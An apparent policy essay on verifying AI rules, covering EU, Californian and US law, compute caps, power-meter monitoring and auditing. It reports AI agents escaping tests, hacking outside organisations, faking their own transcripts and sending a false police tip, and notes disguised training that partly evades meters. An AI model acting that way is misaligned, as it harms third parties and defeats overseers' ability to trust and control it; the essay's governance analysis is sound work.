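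Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing a request or giving inaccurate answers, and these violations are much easier to prove than a dangerous capability. However, models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and the Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

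In serious cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would stop European customers from using the model, but the developer could still use it internally.

It is unclear how far the rules cover internal deployment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act essentially applies to models on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development, even if regulators can't enforce the rules until it launches. Even on that reading, a developer that kept a model solely for its own research might fall outside the rules altogether.

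Governments also rely heavily on what companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be about seven people for each of five leading laboratories if the unit did nothing else.

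### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. On paper, SB 53 therefore covers internal deployment more clearly than the EU's rules do.

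But the developer decides which assessments to carry out and has to summarise only those. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a company can limit what Cal OES learns by examining its internal risks less thoroughly. A ban on known capabilities would similarly give companies a reason not to investigate what their models can do.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

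- theft of a model's weights, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company will often fit none of these categories. The fourth might cover it, but the developer has to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. If the company does report the incident, the report can be brief. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it must include the date, why the incident qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and a short, plain description of what happened. SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a technical investigation.

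The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. The fine would therefore not deter a breach worth a few million dollars, even if the company knew it would be caught.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law gives officials the right to test an unreleased model or sets a minimum number of staff to check what companies submit.

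California may strengthen its law. The governor has ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers escapes like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any theft of unreleased weights and any case of a model getting around its controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would also have to keep the evidence for five years and maintain reasonable systems for detecting incidents. An investigator could later confirm such events from records, whereas a developer's opinion about catastrophic risk is hard to disprove.

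### Testing by agreement

Government institutes can see more than most regulators, but only because companies let them. The UK's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models under voluntary agreements, often before release. By its own count, the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Companies decide which version of a model to provide and for how long. An institute that finds a dangerous ability can warn the developer and its own government, but it can't order the developer to stop using the model.

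An American executive order signed on 2 June invites developers to submit models for up to 30 days of federal review before release, according to the website TensorFeed. In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as self-regulation. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

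Auditors might see models that no customer can use. But the accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors hired by a company also depend on that company for access and income.

### How the escapes of 2026 came to light

Several AI agents broke into or interfered with other organisations' computers this year. These incidents are a rough test of how well outsiders can see what happens in a laboratory. The Australian and Philadelphian cases below draw on Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

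| What happened | Who revealed it | After how long |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible | Within weeks: the incident was under way by 9 July, and OpenAI confirmed it later that month |
| June: an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | Australia's prime minister, after his government learnt of it in September | About three months |
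| July: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders | Anthropic, in a report on unintended actions by its models | About two months before the police heard from Anthropic; public on 9 October |

In all three cases the models' actions left traces on someone else's computers, so the breaches passed the first test of observability. But the victims learned little from those traces. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from the start but marked it as spam. They later called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Australian portal was a government system, yet the government took about three months to learn of the breach. A victim may not notice a breach, or may notice it and blame an ordinary hacker.

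Attribution was also harder than the table of predictions assumed. A model that acts on the internet may look like any other intruder, and the developer's logs may be the best evidence of where it came from, but even those logs can be unreliable. The Institute for Law & AI says that about 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, that 700 took part in the attack and that some successfully faked their own transcripts.

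Disclosure was therefore largely up to the companies. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face. It did not report that in May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

OpenAI has some legal grounds to argue that it had no duty to report. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm to health, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which hackers rarely damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

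The Hugging Face case was also easier to bring under the Act because the agents involved happened to include some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a similar attack by such models alone might not trigger the duty to report.

These incidents are also a poor sample of what happens inside laboratories, just as the known facial recognition searches were a poor sample of what police did. They involve only models that escaped or reached outside systems while working. A model that could help make a weapon would not appear on any list of incidents if nobody had asked it to help make one.

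### What the Commission has asked

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents, including tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story.

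In November the Commission asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission had gained its powers more than three months earlier, but still had to ask the companies for basic facts such as the number of incidents.

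The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers an escape during a test. The Commission might instead argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument succeeds, the Act would give outsiders a better view of unreleased models than its wording suggests.

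Investigating companies over incidents they disclosed could also make them less willing to disclose later ones. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company €30 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that hiding it costs €300 million if someone finds out. A company that cares only about money will report the incident if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%. If regulators halved the cost of reporting, the threshold would fall to 5%. Under the Code of Practice, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests going further by giving those who report protection from penalties, as aviation regulators do. But a company could then escape punishment for carelessness by confessing to it, so the protection would have to exclude reckless or repeated breaches.

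### Employees who speak out

When a breach has no visible effect outside the laboratory, staff may be the only people who can tell outsiders about it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations (2026) told the US Senate that "multiple whistleblower accounts", together with the summer's incidents, warranted a strong response. They also said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

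Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which made speaking out very expensive for some employees. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A contractor or an engineer on another team would have to rely on more general laws. Those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and building a model with a dangerous ability isn't in itself illegal in California.

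The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. This may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed her. A US federal law could fill part of the gap. The Great American AI Act, a draft that members of the House of Representatives published in June, would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers nationwide, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

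A whistleblower can readily show that a company skipped a test or hid an incident, because there will be messages and records. It is harder to show that a model has a forbidden ability, because the proof may be the model itself, and copying it would be theft.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills, none of which is law, would give outsiders more access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

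The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the original version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden some new state laws. Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would check the models.

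Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would, in effect, make the Trump administration's present approach a legal requirement. A clear law might help both governments and developers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* warns that without one, they may be unsure how to manage advanced systems.

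Blocking a release is relatively easy to enforce, because customers and rivals would notice if the company sold the model anyway. But the model would remain on the developer's computers, where staff could still use it to write software or train its successor, and it could still escape. A licence required only for release would therefore regulate only the stage that outsiders can already see.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest inside the laboratory. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. Jacobs says the aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers would have to meet government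 safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If the length of software tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, it will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Evaluators would need standards that still made sense for models far more capable than those Congress had in mind.

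Anthropic has been circulating a weaker draft of its own. Independent evaluators would register with the government, but the laboratories could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for capability limits, because an evaluator might show that a model could help someone make a weapon without being able to show that anyone was about to use it.

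### Should inspectors work inside AI companies?

The case for giving governments access to laboratories starts from the fact that release rules don't cover models used only internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* for the Brennan Center for Justice, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment, favour letting companies design their own precautions while governments check their claims, because companies have much of the expertise and the evidence they disclose would help lawmakers write better rules later. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies trust the companies less and want the government to set the standards and require independent audits.

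The Carnegie approach is easier to start because it needs fewer government experts. But it works only if somebody can check the most important claims, and SB 53 currently gives officials few ways to check them.

Companies can reasonably object that inspectors would learn trade secrets. An evaluator who tests unreleased models may learn about training methods that took years to develop, then take a job with a rival. Confidentiality rules and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival would reduce the risk, but would also make the job less attractive. Regulators could also publish less of what inspectors find, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator instead of the company.

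Inspections could also make theft easier, since each person with access to a model's weights is a potential target for spies. This objection is stronger against sending models to a government laboratory than against placing evaluators in the company, where they could run tests on the developer's machines without taking the weights away.

Some companies may also fear what the government would do with its access. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from parts of its supply chain, although the judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" in restricting its models. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A company in such a dispute might not want officials from the same government on its premises, even if they came from another department. An independent agency with strict limits on sharing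 information would partly address this concern.

The most immediate obstacle is testing capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed system in which CAISI must test each model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a system depends on CAISI's ability to finish its tests on time. The institute adds that with only about five leading laboratories, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

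The cost of testing looks manageable. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If an evaluation cost $2 million and CAISI spent all of the money on testing, it could pay for 50 a year, or ten for each of five laboratories. Finding people to run the evaluations may be harder, because the companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and another OpenAI.

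## Can limits on hidden capabilities be tied to something that can be checked?

When regulators can't observe a capability, they can limit something developers need to create it. Such a rule works only while this proxy stays closely linked to the capability. Most proposals of this kind limit computing power, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains is easier to track than the alternatives. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, whereas data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has many other uses.

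In this scheme, a verifier must confirm that a developer has described its computing work accurately, that the models it describes obey the rules, that its known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. If the verifier catches 95% of false descriptions but only 30% of hidden data centres, a developer that plans its breach carefully will hide a data centre and face a 30% risk of discovery.

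### What each kind of evidence can show

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could in principle do all four jobs, so using several would provide backup if one failed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe similar measures and estimate how long many of them would take with strong political support. The times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, and the $120 billion comes from Baker and colleagues.

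| Evidence | What it can establish | Who gathers it | Time or cost | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data centre probably exists | Any state with satellites | Under a year | Few |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Owners report to a regulator | Under a year; 2–4 years for chips that confirm their own location | Locations and owners |
| Inspectors on site | The declared chips are there | National or international inspectors | Under a year to count chips | Whatever inspectors see |
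| Records of computing work | A declared training run happened as described | A data centre that both sides trust | Years, to build such a centre | Code and model weights, unless well protected |
| Devices beside or inside chips | What kind of work the chips are doing, or exactly which | Equipment that both sides have examined | 2–3 years beside chips, 3–5 inside; $120 billion to replace 4 million chips | Little from power readings, a great deal from full logs |
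| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | A regulator or treaty body | Cheap, with little preparation | Whatever staff reveal |

Governments can photograph data centres by satellite without anyone's permission, but the images probably can't show whether a site contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that the images may not even distinguish a data centre from another industrial building, although cooling equipment is a useful clue. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Satellites may be effective if governments care only about sites with more than 50,000 of these chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

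Following chips from the factory is easier than finding them later. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so a registry could record each new chip as it leaves and inspectors could check a random sample at its declared address. Older chips are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer, shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where such chips are. Governments might accept this kind of disclosure more readily than other kinds, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

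A registry shows where chips are but not what they are doing. To check that, a verifier could ask the developer for a log of its computing work and re-run random segments of a training run to see whether the results match. This is strong evidence, but the developer's code and model weights have to enter the data centre where the re-run takes place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and secure the machines in that data centre while the developer controls what information leaves it, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has already done something similar on a small scale, using chips' security features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in today's chips are secure enough for rival states to rely on.

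Scher and Thiergart favour another method that needs no access to code. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could therefore have a developer divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Cameras and visits could confirm that the wiring stays that way. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. But the slow connections might also rule out harmless work with images or video.

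Staff are the other source of evidence that governments could use soon. OpenAI credited 287 people, excluding Microsoft staff, with contributing to GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development, which would make staff reporting a weaker check as the technology improves.

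### Power meters put to the test

Several researchers tested parts of these schemes in 2026, mostly by measuring electricity. A chip's power use follows a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs a finished one, which engineers call inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) recorded 930 five-second samples from a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

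Five months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had concluded that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Both findings may be right, because Gargiulo measured one chip ten million times a second, and a building's electricity meter gives far less detail.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulations to test whether a power meter for a whole data centre could detect AI training. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tried eight ways of disguising the training, and only one worked against short observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised in that way. In small-scale training, this disguise also required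 roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current on real hardware for 23.4 hours and gave the monitor examples of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, and caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and if that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training.

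False alarms could be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but at that rate 10,000 monitors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns lasting days, which should be possible because large training runs last for months.

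These results weaken the claim's third premise, that outsiders have no cheap evidence of capabilities inside a laboratory. Training a large model leaves a clear electrical trace, and a meter is cheap compared with a chip. Even if fitting a sensor cost $500 (an invented figure), equipping 4 million chips would cost $2 billion, a sixtieth of the price of replacing them. But installing a sensor requires permission from the developer or its government, so the table of predictions still lists the compute threshold as "no" for proof without cooperation. A power reading also can't show what a model is learning. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to complete any of the verifier's four jobs on its own.

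Methods for collecting more detailed records are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that a verifier could later compare it with the developer's declarations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether monitoring already built into the hardware can identify training.

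### How soon could governments use them?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would install monitoring hardware in data centres and send the results to a separate data centre that all sides had inspected. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to be "limited" even after five years.

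Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term. They agree that most of the technology needs years of research, but think that states could verify many agreements very soon if they let inspectors in to do what the technology can't yet do. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use the same data centres for secret work, which makes such access much harder to grant. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how states will trade off transparency against security. A government regulating its own companies could probably work to the shorter timetable.

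### A cap on training, from definition to breach

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply. They first have to define the quantity. For a common type of language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) that it processes. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses

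6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

and is legal. A model with a trillion parameters and the same data uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ and is not. The governments also have to decide whether later rounds of training count towards the total. In this example they do.

Inspectors can count chips and the hours they run, though they can't count operations directly. A leading chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, the cap equals about 69 million chip-hours.

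Next, a developer declares that it has 40,000 of these chips, which gives it 96 million chip-hours over 100 days. It says it used 40 million to train one new model and 50 million to serve customers, and that the chips were idle for the other 6 million.

The verifier then checks each part of this account. Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the registry and look for signs that the developer has others elsewhere. A trusted data centre re-runs segments of the declared training. Sensors test whether the remaining chips were serving customers or idle, as declared. The declared run is 29 million chip-hours below the cap, so a breach is impossible as long as fewer than 29 million chip-hours are unexplained. But unexplained hours add up over time, and if the checks leave 5% of the total unexplained in each 100-day period, there will be room for a breach after about 20 months.

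Suppose the sensors show that 35 million of the hours declared as customer service were spent on training. Adding the declared run brings the total to 75 million chip-hours, or about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. This breaks the cap only if all of it went into one model. If it went into two, the developer has made a false declaration but stayed within the cap. To find out which happened, the verifier needs copies of the models saved at different stages of training. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on advanced AI, would let an international agency obtain these copies on request and pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. The agency would share details of a declared run with other governments only if it found a violation.

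The developer might refuse to hand over the copies. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, but that inference proved wrong in Iraq. Making refusal itself a breach, with its own penalty, would be safer because nobody would have to guess what the developer is hiding. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest gradually stronger responses, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the chips. If a cloud company rents out the chips, requiring it to report suspicious customers would help settle who was responsible, because a company that knew and stayed silent would share the blame.

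### When the proxy drifts away from the capability

A verifier could do all this perfectly and still miss a dangerous model. Governments care about what a model can do, and the computation needed to give it a particular ability falls over time.

A fixed cap on training computation becomes less effective over time, partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose that improvements halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ when the cap began. The developer would have complied with the cap throughout, so inspectors would find no violation.

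Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work behind them. A rule could count the computation used to train the stronger model toward the new model's total, but verifiers would have to trace where the training data came from, and text is much harder to trace than chips.

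Third, a finished model can do better if it uses more computation when it answers, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and none of this counts as training. A better scaffold can have a similar effect, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from further training or heavier use of models that already exist, and acknowledge that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a good enough proxy. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring everything the model does there, but that is much more intrusive than a cap.

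The proxy is also imprecise for reasons unrelated to time. A very large model might be harmless, and a small one trained for a narrow military purpose might be dangerous. Baker and colleagues stress that checking whether a developer followed a technical rule is a separate task from showing that the rule reduces the danger.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* calls compute caps "blunt proxies" that companies would learn to work around. It recommends precise limits on capabilities such as autonomous replication, and cites nuclear rules as a model, including the threshold of 8 kg of plutonium that inspectors treat as significant. But the plutonium threshold is also a proxy, because inspectors can weigh the ingredient without knowing whether anyone can build a bomb. The threshold has stayed useful because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly.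 Compute is a worse proxy because algorithms improve quickly, but replacing it with a capability threshold would bring back the difficulties of testing for the capability.

### The cost of lowering the threshold

Governments could respond by lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ after six. The number of chips in the example needed to reach the cap in 100 days would fall from about 29,000 to 3,600 and then to 450. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

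Lowering the threshold keeps the proxy close to the capability but gives up some of the ease of checking that made the proxy attractive. Each cut brings more organisations under inspection, including universities and small companies that pose little danger, and leaves less room for error. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A forbidden run on 450 chips could fit within the margin of error at a single large data centre.

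Old models are a further difficulty. A developer may have legally trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations before the cap fell below that level. If governments let the developer keep it, the lower cap protects developers who were already ahead, and their rivals will resent it. If governments order the developer to delete it, inspectors have to confirm that no copy remains.

Governments could instead try to stop the improvements. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that combines compute thresholds with a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. They think it would be sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that new development methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. A research ban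 would also require inspectors to look for ideas, and a researcher may need only a few chips to test a better algorithm.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep any fixed level of computation or capability out of reach indefinitely. They therefore think verification should concentrate on the most advanced models, giving society time to prepare defences before others catch up. Such a limit could succeed, but because it would end once defences were ready, it would be closer to a delay than to a red line.

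### Auditing how developers work

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the process by which companies develop and deploy AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Besides tests at fixed points in training, such rules might require a developer to record who approved a model's internal use and to keep its weights behind specified security. These steps leave dated records that an auditor can check.

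An auditor can also learn a lot from a sample. If a developer had to complete 200 such steps in a year and missed ten, an auditor who examined 50 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missed step, provided that the records were genuine. Sensors and registries could help confirm the records. For example, if a log shows that training stopped for a test on 3 March, the power readings should show a pause that day.

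Process rules also go out of date more slowly than compute caps. A duty to test a model before staff use it is useful even if the model took little computation to train. Governments still need to decide which developers the duty covers, and in practice they will probably use a compute threshold. But they can set this threshold well below the level they would choose for a ban, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to test the model.

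An audit can't establish that the required tests are good ones. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every required test on the right model and reported the results honestly, even though the tests no longer measured the danger. Process rules are therefore proxies too, and they stay useful only if someone has the authority to change the tests as models improve.

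## What besides observability decides whether a ban lasts?

Sensors and audits make hidden conduct easier to see, but this helps only if observability makes bans last. Most of the cases so far don't show whether it does, because the more visible breaches also differed in what violators stood to gain and in who enforced the rule. It is more useful to look at cases where a visible practice continues or a ban on hidden conduct holds. British police scan faces openly and do so more every year, while scientists in closed laboratories have largely kept to bans on cloning people and editing embryos.

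### Scanning faces in the open

London's Metropolitan Police usually run live facial recognition from a marked van, with signs to tell passers-by. They first tested the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and have used it regularly since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported that it led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. That was about one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned. The force counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving black people, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

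Use has grown since. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, or about five million a year. It lists 14 forces in England and Wales that have used the technology and says the government is adding 40 vans to the ten it had already provided. In May the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time.

London's Metropolitan Police is also moving live facial recognition from vans to fixed cameras, which passers-by are less likely to notice. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed cameras mounted on street furniture and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reported that crime in the area fell by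 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but that comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes. Permanent cameras are due on Oxford Street this month, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is considering live recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events.

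London has expanded its use of live facial recognition despite disappointing results. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests, according to Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

Britain has no ban on police use of facial recognition and no Act of Parliament written for it, so the limits come from human rights, data protection and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because their rules did not make clear whom officers could look for or where. The Metropolitan Police later adopted a more detailed policy, which the High Court upheld in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows scanning in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to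 protect events and important sites, and to find someone whom intelligence places at a particular location.

Crime hotspots cover a large area. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the police divide London into hexagons and treat those in the top 25% for crime within each local command area as hotspots. The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, so the court did not decide whether scanning on this scale is necessary. It also declined to consider permanent cameras.

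One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, had been stopped near London Bridge in 2024 because the software matched him to a picture of his brother. He knew what had happened and who had done it, and a campaign group, Big Brother Watch, supported his case. His complaint does about as well as any could on the four tests of observability. He lost because the court found the policy clear enough, and he plans to appeal.

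The government plans a new law that would regulate the scanning rather than end it. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police could still scan wherever they believed wanted people might be present. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner had asked in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) whether the new body would have enough resources and what its powers would be.

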